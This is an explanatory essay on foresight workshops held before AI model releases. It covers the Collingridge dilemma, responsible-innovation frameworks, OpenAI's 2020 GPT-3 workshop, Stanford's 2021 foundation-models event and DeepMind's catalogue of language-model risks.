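# Foresight workshops before the release of AI models: methods, results and effect on decisions

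## What a pre-release foresight exercise is and how one is planned

A foresight exercise is an organised attempt to identify the possible effects of a technology early enough to act on them. An exercise held before or during the release of an artificial-intelligence model usually asks people from several disciplines what good and harm the model may do, through a workshop, a series of interviews or a round of written scenarios. Developers run some of these exercises, and academic researchers run others. The methods draw on futures studies, safety engineering and research on technology policy.

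In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, had to decide who should get access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Foresight exercises are meant to inform such decisions. Early signs from training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. In the model's system card, which presents its test results and the company's safety reasoning, Anthropic reports that for the first time it held a 24-hour internal review before letting its own staff use a model widely. Staff got access on 24 February. In testing, the model on its own found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help defenders repair software, but also help attackers break into it. Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work and withheld it from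 everyone else. It states in a footnote to the system card that its policy on catastrophic risk did not require this restriction.

Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in June it put the next version on general sale as Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 redirects risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, and the company accepted that this would also affect some legitimate scientific and security work. Anthropic gave only trusted partners access to its twin, Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted. US export controls then cut off access to Mythos 5 for a time. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company later restored access for a set of American organisations, and vetted security teams and life scientists can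 now apply to use the model's successor.

Anthropic says it limited the release to partners because of findings from tests of a working model. Such tests show what a model can do, but they are much less useful for predicting who will want to use it that way, who will be harmed, and how employers, hospitals or courts will change the way they work once they have it. A foresight exercise examines these questions.

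### Why nobody can list a language model's uses in advance

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next. Developers do not write its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, explains that the model consists of layers of simple connected units, and that an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the model makes a mistake in training. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The same model can then summarise a contract, write software or play a character in a story, although nobody specified those uses one by one.

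*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from Anthropic (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), tries to separate what is predictable about such systems from what is not. It starts from scaling laws, the regular curves by which a model's average prediction error falls as developers add data, computing power and size. Particular skills can improve suddenly even though the average error falls smoothly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The paper compares this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. A developer could therefore predict that a larger model would be better overall without knowing which skills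 would improve.

Users are a second source of surprise. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for their players, who found that with the right inputs they could use the game to discuss any topic with the model. To show how the same openness can lead to harm, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict from short descriptions which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. Language models were not typically used for this, and the group believes they should not be.

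The models in that paper are long out of date, but the difficulty remains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Testing can also become less informative as models improve. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that those tests could no longer measure its capabilities, and the company fell back on noisy trend lines and its staff's impressions.

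### What "before release" can mean

Release is any step that gives people outside the developer access to a model, from a private trial to public availability. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from most closed to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers have less control over how people use a more open model, while keeping a model more closed concentrates power with the developer.

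Staged release means opening access to a model in steps, with time to observe the effects between them. For instance, outside auditors or expert testers may get the model before the public does. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia, treats every stage as a chance to examine how people use the model and to add safety measures. The number of users matters as well as the model's formal status, because the scale of access affects how well anyone can manage the risks. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on whether people have the equipment and skill to use it. A freely downloadable model is of little use to someone without the computers to run it, while a closed model can reach millions of people through a simple website.

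"Before release" can refer to at least three moments, and an exercise can do different things at each. Before training, a developer can still change the data or the purpose, or drop the project, but has no model to examine. Before a private trial, it has a model and must decide whom to let in and with what safeguards. Before general access, it can also draw on what trial users did, but it has already paid for the training and may have customers waiting. The GPT-3 workshop of October 2020 took place during a private trial.

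Some steps are also easier to undo than others. The company could withdraw Mythos 5, though doing so disrupted customers, because the model ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of its weights (the learned connection strengths), and its safeguards are also easier to remove. If a developer plans to publish weights, only an exercise held before publication can change who gets the model.

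### The Collingridge dilemma and responsible innovation

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the underlying problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. Control becomes harder partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

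Policymakers face a version of this with AI, which the international report calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon risks useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though writers who borrow it often leave them out. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that still work tolerably when someone has made a mistake, manage entrenchment, and favour "corrigible" decisions, meaning those whose errors people can detect and correct. Staged release follows this advice fairly closely, since it lets people learn something about a model while access is still narrow. Genus and Stirling add that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may concern a whole class of similar decisions. A group discussing a new model can therefore reason from earlier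 technologies even when it knows little about this one.

It is unclear how far ahead such reasoning can reach. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) collect psychological evidence that people undervalue distant outcomes, misread feedback in complex systems, miss failures that cascade from one system to the next and neglect rare disasters. They also cite a proposal to simulate future uses of a technology only once it reaches about level 4 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (a system in full operation). *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia, responds to two broader complaints: that speculation about AI feeds hype and distracts from present harms, and that it rests on predictions likely to prove false. The essay proposes speculating only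 within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and the society that will receive it. The case for speculating within that limit seems sound, but it is less helpful for a model whose abilities may jump.

Responsible innovation is the best-known attempt to address Collingridge's problem in practice. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten gave it a widely used framework with four parts. Anticipation means exploring what might happen, including unintended effects, without claiming to predict it. Reflection means examining the innovators' purposes, motives and assumptions. Inclusion means involving members of the public and others with a stake. Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" based on what the other three reveal.

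A workshop can supply the first three parts in an afternoon, but responsiveness depends on people who may not attend. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement has stayed marginal because the key commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. They also warn that responsible innovation can be reduced to advice on how to carry out a plan, neglecting the earlier question of which plan to choose. Both points apply to language models, since an exercise that begins after training has finished can shape the safeguards and who gets access, but not the decision to build the model.

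### Foresight, red teaming, testing and forecasting

People often confuse foresight with several other methods developers use to look for trouble before release. The methods differ in what they need at the start and what they deliver.

| Activity | What it takes in | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foresight exercise | A description of the technology and its setting, with or without a working model, and the participants' knowledge of the people and institutions involved | Possible consequences, the people they would affect, and options for responding |
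| Red teaming | A working model, and testers who try to make it behave harmfully | Examples of harmful behaviour and of safeguards that fail |
| Capability testing | A working model and a fixed set of tasks | Scores, which a developer can compare with a threshold |
| Forecasting | A precisely worded question about a future event | A probability |

OpenAI's work on GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, shows how red teaming feeds into testing. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten began with early versions that were still in development, 30 then tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 tested later candidates. In the final phase, 65 testers used the model through the phone app. During testing, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice.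 OpenAI restricted it to preset voices and built a detector that cuts off any other. In the company's internal tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voices.

OpenAI rated the model for four kinds of severe risk, and its rule allowed public release only if the model scored "medium" or below after safeguards. GPT-4o scored "low" on three of them and just reached "medium" on the fourth, persuasion.

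A foresight exercise can start from a description of a system, before the system exists. Fröhling and colleagues applied a foresight method to a chatbot companion already in wide use and to a "death app" that exists only as a concept. Such an exercise can suggest that people will grow attached to a talking machine, but measuring how many do requires a study of users.

Forecasting and foresight both deal with the future, but they produce different kinds of answers. The international report includes forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for 2030, made with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The scenarios range from stagnation to accelerating progress. A forecast needs a question that somebody can later settle, such as whether a model will pass a given test by a given date. A scenario can describe a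 chain of events that nobody yet knows how to phrase as a question, which makes it hard to score afterwards.

In practice, these methods overlap. OpenAI asked its testers to look for "novel potential risks" as well as to break safeguards, and their brief included the risk that users would treat the model as a person, which is close to a foresight question. Mixing the methods does no harm as long as nobody takes a list of imagined harms as proof that a model is dangerous, or a clean red-teaming report as proof that its effects on society will be good.

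### Four stages, with the planning first

*Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025), a short workshop paper from the University of Michigan, gives a practical account of how to organise the whole process. It reviews the literature of futures studies, safety engineering and anticipatory governance (the study of how institutions can prepare for new technologies) and compares it with what computer scientists do. According to the paper, many computer scientists think that social effects are impossible to foresee, or that they will happen whatever computer scientists do. Those who try to foresee them tend to look for technical errors and rarely discuss remedies.

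The paper divides anticipation into planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. During planning, the team decides who takes part and on what terms, checks whether it has enough time, money and expertise, and finds whatever is missing. In the foresight stage, participants describe possible futures and judge how likely and how desirable each one is. The paper stresses that these judgements are partly political, although engineers tend to treat them as technical. Action and governance covers changes to the design, monitoring after launch, channels for complaints and, if the team cannot reduce the risk enough, a decision to stop. Evaluation covers how the team ran the exercise, what it wrote down and what it did as a result. The accuracy of the predictions is a poor measure of the exercise, because a harm the team foresaw will not occur if the team prevents it.

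*Governing AI Proactively* (Katzman, 2025) describes the aim as "anticipatory capacity", meaning that a team has the methods, resources and enough freedom of action to foresee more of what may happen and to respond when something goes wrong. By this definition, foresight is incomplete without the later stages, and some developers seem to want those stages too. Google researchers built Farsight to help developers think of risks in the AI applications they are designing, and its users also asked for help with remedies.

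The planning stage involves five decisions. Katzman and colleagues explain them through an imagined case in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs considers piloting a chatbot app, built on a language model, for veterans who want mental-health support and are waiting in a backlog for a human counsellor. No team has tested the framework on this case, but it shows how each early choice limits the possible results.

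#### Who takes part

A group of engineers and managers would probably talk about wrong answers and server costs. If transgender veterans and social scientists also take part, the group is more likely to discuss whether the chatbot might exclude some users because of who they are, or handle a sensitive disclosure badly. The same people can later help design the chatbot's responses, and at evaluation the department can check whether they trust what it did and whether their comments changed later versions.

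#### How to bound the system

The team might define the system as the app alone, but Katzman and colleagues would include the counselling service around it. This wider definition adds two risks that can arise even if the software works correctly. Veterans may come to depend on the chatbot, and fewer may take up human counselling when their turn comes. Remedies would include staff training and a policy on how the app fits with other care. The department would also have to track whether the app supports or disrupts its other services.

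The department can choose which settings to examine more easily than the developer of a general-purpose model can, because it knows who its users are, why they have come and which service the chatbot accompanies. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to pick a few settings out of thousands and leave the rest unexamined. The case of AI Dungeon suggests that they could easily miss the important one.

#### Which outcomes count

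If the team counts only technical failures, heavy use of the app will look like success. Katzman and colleagues raise the possibility that the department will cite this usage as a reason to cut in-person services. Red teamers could attack the chatbot for months without finding this risk, because the harm would come from a budget decision. If the team includes access to care in its list of outcomes, it can ask for a commitment before the pilot begins that the chatbot will not be used to save money. It can also plan to measure whether veterans, especially those the service already reaches poorly, get more or less care.

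#### Which methods to use

The proposed plan for the chatbot combines red teaming, which can find rare and dangerous replies, with workshops in which veterans discuss when they would trust it. The plan should also still work if the government changes. Veterans may tell the chatbot about an abortion, for example, and if abortion later became illegal, the stored conversations could be used against them, so the team should decide at the outset how to protect that data. Afterwards, the team should ask which methods found real harms and led to improvements, and which were only for show.

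#### How to answer the findings

The hardest case for this chatbot is a veteran in crisis. The app could alert the police or follow a support plan the veteran drew up beforehand, and both options are risky. Katzman and colleagues want the team to work through that choice during planning and, before launch, to set up escalation rules, an outside advisory body and a way to notify a veterans' hospital. The evaluation would then cover how well the department handled any harm that occurred.

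The fifth decision is the one a workshop's organisers are least able to make alone. They can invite the right people and choose sound methods on their own authority, but only someone with power over the product can promise to delay, change or cancel it. Katzman and colleagues write that thorough anticipation takes time, labour and money, and they expect even well-meaning firms to struggle to provide these under pressure from shareholders and competitors.

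## An open discussion among experts: the GPT-3 workshop of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. They worked in computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science, communications, cyber policy and other fields. The format was about as simple as a foresight exercise can be. The participants held an open discussion of two broad questions: what large language models can and cannot do, and how their widespread use would affect society. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), written afterwards by a few of the participants, is the source of nearly all public knowledge of the meeting.

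### A model already in use

OpenAI had finished GPT-3 well before the meeting. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including pseudonymous OpenAI staff. One of these staff members recalled that the company held back its paper on the model for some months and then made it deliberately dull because of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind. The paper came out in May 2020 without a blog post. It still alarmed Deep Ganguli, then HAI's research director, who later wrote up the workshop with three others. He saw no sign in the data that progress was slowing and wanted to help steer the technology (Field, 2025, *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*).

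Outsiders got access on 11 June through an application programming interface, or API. Their software sent text to the model on OpenAI's computers and received text back, so they never held a copy of the model. In the launch announcement, OpenAI (2020) wrote that "we can't anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology" and gave this as a reason to start with a private trial. In July, early users posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and public interest surged. On 22 September, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. By then, tens of thousands of people and firms had applied to use the API.

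The workshop took place four months after the first outside access, three weeks after the Microsoft deal and thirteen months before general access. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, citing progress with its safeguards. Access had widened steadily in the meantime. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* gives OpenAI's figures for March 2021 as more than 300 apps, tens of thousands of developers and 4.5 billion words a day.

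By October 2020 the participants could not influence the training of GPT-3 or the licence to Microsoft, but they could still give useful advice on who should get access next, which uses to refuse and what to test first. They also had more evidence than an earlier meeting would have had, because people outside OpenAI had been trying the model for months and had found abilities that the GPT-3 paper barely showed.

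### Candour and accountability under the Chatham House Rule

The participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear at a meeting but not to reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. Chatham House, the London policy institute where the rule originated, recommends it for sensitive subjects.

GPT-3 was a sensitive subject for most of the likely attendees. An OpenAI employee could admit to doubts about the company's access policy, and an academic who hoped for access could criticise it. One participant called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system for which asking whether it was AGI was not a dumb question. In 2020 a researcher might well have hesitated to say this under their own name.

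Anonymity makes the discussion harder for outsiders to assess. BigDATAwire's *AI Experts Discuss Implications of GPT-3* (2021) notes that the public does not know who attended from outside OpenAI and HAI. Accounts also differ on who was in charge. BigDATAwire describes a meeting led by OpenAI in partnership with HAI, while Lynch's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (2021), written for HAI, says the institute convened it. Tamkin and colleagues attribute opinions to "one participant", "some" or "several". Readers therefore cannot ask a speaker years later what they meant, or tell whether a reassuring remark about disinformation came from someone who studies propaganda or from someone whose employer was selling the model.

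The rule also makes it hard to judge the guest list, which Katzman and colleagues treat as the first decision in planning. The published description mentions only researchers. The group discussed the jobs of content moderators and the model's bias against religious and racial minorities, but there is no sign that moderators were invited or that anyone spoke on behalf of those minorities.

### Whether GPT-3 understands, and whether that matters

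GPT-3 was over 100 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could perform new tasks after seeing a few examples in the user's text. Participants found it remarkable that this ability came from little more than extra size and data. One compared the steady improvement with size to a law of physics, and several expected it to continue in much larger models.

Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood anything. Some thought understanding required intentions, or the ability to act on requests in the real world. Others required only that a model not fail on inputs that wouldn't confuse a human, but thought GPT-3 still did. A third group thought understanding required a grasp of cause and effect, and argued that a language model only picks up correlations in its training text. One participant replied that a big enough body of text contains "natural experiments", cases where circumstances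 differ in a way that reveals a cause, and that a model might learn from these much as people do. Still others thought the debate was beside the point, and mentioned a man who had won the French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

The dispute affects which harms one would look for. If only performance matters, GPT-3 could change an industry whether or not it understands language, and the thing to study is where firms will use it. Other participants worried about rare failures, because a system that is right 99 times in 100 may be fine for drafting adverts but dangerous in medicine. The group did not settle the matter, and it could have done more to work out what each view implied for release.

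There was more agreement that future models would learn from images and sound as well as text. Lynch points out that OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 that produces pictures from descriptions, shortly after the workshop. The prediction may not show foresight, because OpenAI's researchers may already have known about the project. Outsiders cannot find out whether those researchers made the prediction, because the workshop was held under the Chatham House Rule.

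Much of the technical discussion repeated points that OpenAI had made in May. One participant complained that training gives every word equal weight, although people care far more about a wrong age than a misplaced preposition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, makes the same complaint and proposes learning from human feedback and adding images. Most of what the workshop contributed came from its second half, on society, when participants discussed access, labour and authority.

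### Who gets access, and how long the lead would last

One participant said GPT-3's "capability surface" was too large for anyone to make sure that every use was safe. Ganguli and Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who also worked on the summary, developed this idea with colleagues in the 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models". They add that developers may not be able to discover the harms of larger models in advance by experimenting on small ones.

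Participants accepted that the API gave OpenAI more control than publishing the model would have. Shevlane explains that the company could scan the text going in and out, vet developers before they launched an app, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. But participants asked who was getting access, and why. They also wanted a large community of outsiders to attack the model and find its faults, which is difficult if few people can use it. OpenAI was already struggling to give outsiders access. In September it wrote that it had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic programme and was starting with a very limited number. Its controls therefore kept out most of the researchers who might have found problems, along with the spammers.

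Participants suggested that a developer in OpenAI's position might have a lead of six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, the only figure given in the discussion of society. This was close to what had happened with GPT-2. By Shevlane's account, other groups had released their own copies of it within four to seven months. Many participants concluded from the estimate that the leading developers should use their short head start to set norms for everyone else. Some added that copying would get easier as computers improved.

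The estimate is too vague to score as a forecast because it doesn't specify whether a rival company's private model would count, or only a copy that anyone could download. Shevlane found no free equivalent of GPT-3 as late as February 2022. The distinction matters because the two cases call for different policies. A second company with its own API could adopt OpenAI's rules on use, whereas a free copy would let people avoid those rules.

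For the time that remained, the participants suggested giving universities more computing power, so that academics could do research to inform deployment, and passing a law requiring people to disclose when AI has written a text. One participant asked how to measure whether language models were benefiting society, and the others agreed that this was important and hard.

### The price of disinformation

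GPT-3 could write false news stories, essays and tweets that read well. Before the workshop, OpenAI had asked people to tell the model's news articles from human ones. They judged the most convincing article correctly only 12% of the time.

Participants disagreed about how much machine-written propaganda would matter. One was sceptical, because photography and Photoshop had raised similar fears and the public had learned to be wary. Another objection was that propaganda writers may be paid so little that a machine would save little money. Others thought that automation would cost far less than hiring and training writers. Both sides agreed that somebody should measure the costs.

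This was probably the most useful exchange of the meeting, because it turned a general fear into a question that evidence could answer and identified the quantity on which the answer depends. However, comparing costs leaves out persuasiveness. One participant asked the group to imagine future models that were highly persuasive on any subject, which a campaign might use even if they cost more than people. Another expected that readers and platforms would become unable to recognise machine-written lies from the text alone, so platforms would have to rely on metadata, such as which account posted a message and when. Someone also suggested using cryptography to prove where genuine media came from.

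### Nine remedies for bias

GPT-3 had picked up racial, gender and religious prejudices from its training text. Participants thought there was no universal definition of a fair model, because acceptable language depends on who is speaking and where. One pointed out that all data are biased in some way, so the aim should be to address the biases that are harmful by some legal or moral standard. Discrimination law, with its list of protected groups, might be a starting point. Another participant compared the problem to moderating a social network, where people disagree about a great deal but nearly everyone wants to remove child abuse images and serious threats of violence.

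Tamkin and colleagues list nine possible remedies:

- changing the training data before training begins
- tagging the training data, so that the model learns to tell different kinds of content apart
- training the model to be more aware of facts
- training it further on a smaller body of text with the desired qualities
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer
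- training a second model to filter what the first one writes
- wording the instructions carefully, to make better use of what the model already knows
- building a wider set of bias tests to run before deployment
- red teaming at scale, with trusted partners and through limited commercial access

Participants objected to several of these and thought none of them sufficient. Using human feedback requires deciding who gives it and who chooses those people. A filter can silence the people it is meant to protect, for example when members of a minority reclaim a word that others use as a slur. Changes to the training data are hard to judge in a general-purpose model, since researchers usually study bias in one particular use. Some participants also said that a company like OpenAI had no standing to settle such matters for society. This was in tension with a wish expressed in the same meeting that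 leading developers should set norms for the field, and the group did not reconcile the two positions.

Some participants wanted to rule out certain uses altogether. They gave running a suicide hotline as an example of a use that no existing technique could make safe, and contrasted it with the simple task of detecting patterns in text. One participant thought it essential that a human be involved whenever the model generates text.

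OpenAI was already doing some of this. By 18 September its published rules required a review before any app went live, and reviewers asked how open-ended and how risky the app was. The company listed content filters and human oversight among the measures that could make an app safer. The workshop is therefore only one possible source of these ideas in OpenAI's later policies.

### Jobs, and the missing benefits

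Participants discussed work only briefly. They noted that jobs involving reading and writing range from enjoyable, like creative writing, to traumatic, like moderating violent content. They asked which of these jobs machines should take over, and one warned that leaving the choice to companies would probably turn out badly. The record includes no estimate of how many jobs were at risk or how soon. Participants also briefly discussed possible changes in how students write essays and how teachers mark them. One participant proposed giving API access to groups from many parts of society and treating their experience as an early sign of wider changes.

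The published account says very little about benefits. It touches on them indirectly, in the thought that a machine could spare people some miserable work and in the request for a way to measure social good. It doesn't say who stood to gain from GPT-3, or how much. The GPT-3 paper also concentrates on harms, but it briefly names some good uses and explains that it focuses on harms to encourage work on them. The workshop's question about "societal effects" was neutral, so the account's emphasis may reflect what the participants found urgent, or what the four writers chose to keep.

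The gap makes the results harder to use. Restricting access to GPT-3 delayed any good it might do, and a developer that knows only the possible harms cannot judge whether a given delay is worthwhile. It also cannot tell which groups should get access first if it wants the trial to do some good.

### What an open discussion can produce

Tamkin and colleagues end with a research agenda. Its questions include how to share out access while balancing security, fairness and the ability of other scientists to check results. Others are what tests would show that a model is safe for a particular use, and whether to worry more about profit-seeking spammers or about governments running disinformation campaigns. BigDATAwire's verdict was "many urgent questions and very few answers".

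That is a respectable result for a single meeting about an unfamiliar technology. People cannot forecast an event until someone has described it, and a ranking of a dozen risks after a few hours of discussion would mostly have reflected first impressions. The mix of disciplines also seems to have helped, since the list of options runs from training methods to disclosure law, and few engineers or lawyers would have produced all of it alone.

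But the published results give a developer no grounds for a decision. They do not rank the risks or assign probabilities, and without probabilities nobody can check later whether the group was well calibrated. No proposal has a person or organisation responsible for it, and no finding would have obliged OpenAI to delay or narrow access. In the disinformation dispute, a little more work might have produced something OpenAI could act on. OpenAI already had outside researchers studying misuse, including a team at the Middlebury Institute. Participants could have asked one such team to compare the cost of producing a convincing false article with GPT-3 and with a human writer, and asked OpenAI to say in advance what result would make it tighten its rules. Perhaps OpenAI's staff made such plans in private, but the summary records none, and OpenAI did not mention the workshop when it announced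 general access.

### Stanford's public workshop of August 2021

Ten months later, on 23 and 24 August 2021, Stanford held a much more open event. Its new Center for Research on Foundation Models used "foundation model" to mean a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as GPT-3. The programme had four sessions, on opportunities and responsibility, technology, industry, and harms (Stanford CRFM, 2021). Speakers appeared under their own names and affiliations, and the centre posted recordings. They included Clark, by then at Anthropic; Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face.

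The organisers set ten guiding questions, compared with two at the 2020 meeting. The first was which applications and communities might benefit most. Others concerned unequal effects, redress for people harmed, norms for release, and the concentration of power in a few companies. However, the event covered a whole class of models and was not tied to a particular release decision.

Because the workshop was open, outsiders could criticise it while it was going on. According to Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), critics thought the organisers took the benefits of foundation models for granted and treated their spread as inevitable. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute objected that the new name cut the technology off from earlier criticism, including that of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired after a dispute over a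 paper on large language models. Percy Liang, the centre's director, replied that a foundation is only an unfinished part of a house, and that these foundations were shaky.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter, "Is 'Don't' a possible answer here?" She wondered whether industry would listen if academics and governments gave that answer. Her question applies at least as well to the 2020 workshop, where participants considered keeping GPT-3 out of some uses. Nothing in the published account suggests that they discussed withdrawing the model, and Microsoft had already licensed it.

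## Workshops that produce a catalogue of risks or a map of one threat

The GPT-3 workshop produced a record of arguments. Within about a year, two other groups began work on more structured results. One, at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, compiled a catalogue of the risks of language models in general. The other brought together OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It mapped the points at which someone could disrupt a single threat, covert propaganda.

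### DeepMind's catalogue of 21 risks

DeepMind's researchers worked from autumn 2020, when the GPT-3 workshop took place, to summer 2021. They wrote a long report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), and then a shorter conference paper, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022).

According to the 2022 paper, the group first held horizon-scanning workshops and discussions among DeepMind researchers from several disciplines. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for risks that are just emerging or have not yet appeared. To understand each risk better and find any it had missed, the group then read research in philosophy, political science, gender studies and computer science, along with policy papers, reports by civil society organisations and news articles. Finally, it looked for common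 themes and sorted 21 risks into six areas.

The 2021 report describes the process the other way round, with the group collecting risks from published sources and adding more from its own experience. Neither account separates the risks raised in the workshops from those found by reading, so outsiders cannot tell what the workshops added beyond what a thorough literature search would have found. Another company would want to know this before holding its own workshops.

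| Risk area in the 2021 report | How the harm comes about | One of the risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity (4 risks) | The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training text | It works less well for speakers of some languages and dialects |
| Information hazards (3) | The model reveals true information that is private or dangerous | It leaks private data |
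| Misinformation harms (3) | The model treats false or poor information as probable | It gives wrong medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses (4) | Someone sets out to do harm with the model | Disinformation becomes cheaper |
| Human-computer interaction harms (3) | People converse with the model much as they would with a person | They trust it too much |
| Automation, access and environmental harms (4) | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Jobs get worse |

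Sorting risks mainly by cause is useful because risks with the same cause may have the same remedy. For instance, careful filtering of the training text can reduce both abusive language and leaks of private data. A single list also makes it easier to notice when reducing one risk worsens another, which an engineer responsible for only one of them might miss. Researchers had found that methods for removing toxic language made models work less well for marginalised groups, partly because the filters too often mistook African American English for abuse.

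### What "observed" and "anticipated" mean

Weidinger and colleagues label a risk "observed" if there is already evidence of it in language models, and "anticipated" if nobody has yet observed it in them but it seems likely enough to deserve attention. In the 2021 report, they called for a mitigation strategy and tests for every observed risk, and for more analysis of how likely every anticipated risk was and in what circumstances it would matter.

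About half the risks in the 2022 paper are anticipated rather than observed. They include help with cyberattacks, personalised fraud, excessive reliance on chatbots that seem human, and a decline in the quality of jobs. The paper gives evidence and possible remedies for each observed risk, but only outlines the anticipated ones because there was less to report. Developers therefore get less guidance on the risks that most require foresight.

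Unequal access to the benefits of language models also changed label, from an observed risk in 2021 to an anticipated one in 2022. This may be because the 2021 case for it relied on the history of other technologies, while the 2022 definition of an observed risk counts only evidence from language models. Anyone checking how many anticipated harms later occurred will therefore get a slightly different answer from each version.

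### Private data, from origin to remedy

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the catalogue's entry on leaks of private data with an invented conversation. A user asks for the address and phone number of a named Facebook employee, and the model answers with a street address.

Personal information gets into the model through its training text, which developers gather largely from the web. A person's details may be there only because someone else posted them or a company lost their data. The model can memorise passages and repeat them. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2 estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies of training text, and some of the copies contained personal details. The researchers did not have to trick the model into producing these copies, and larger models memorise more.

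Lee Luda, a commercial chatbot from the South Korean company ScatterLab, had already given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Users brought a class action, and the authorities fined the company for harvesting user data without consent.

Before training, a developer can remove private information from the text, although this may be impractical with so many web pages. During training, it can use differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much anyone can infer about a single person from the data. According to the 2022 paper, researchers had fine-tuned only small models this way, and nobody had established whether it would work for training a large model from scratch. After training, the developer can restrict who uses the model and for what.

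Weidinger and colleagues point out that a remedy applied later can be more practical than one applied at the problem's origin, and they recommend using several at once. In 2021, restricting access was the only one of the three remedies that the developer of a large model could be confident of applying, and only while it kept the weights private.

The catalogue separates leaks from the risk that a model might correctly infer something private about a person, such as their sexual orientation, from what they write. Removing personal data from the training text would not reliably prevent such inferences, because the model may never have seen any data about that person. Wrong guesses can also lead to discrimination if people believe them. A workshop that grouped leaks and inferences under "privacy" might have chosen a remedy for only one of them.

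### What DeepMind left out, and who took part

The catalogue leaves out benefits, which some other foresight methods cover. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they do not weigh benefits against risks, as a full ethical evaluation would have to. A developer could use the list to decide what to fix, but would need other evidence to decide whether the model was worth releasing.

The 2022 paper also leaves out specific applications, apart from general-purpose chatbots. It gives psychotherapy chatbots as an example of what it excludes, so it would not cover the veterans' chatbot that Katzman and colleagues imagine. Nobody could foresee the cuts to in-person care in that scenario by studying the model alone.

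The group also excluded harms from training, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and harms that depend on capabilities several years away. It left out models that combine language with images or robotics, although participants in the GPT-3 workshop widely expected models to learn from images and sound. These limits made the claims easier to support with evidence, but they also made the exercise less forward-looking than its name suggests, since most of the entries are small extensions of known problems. The group called its work a snapshot and expected to update it.

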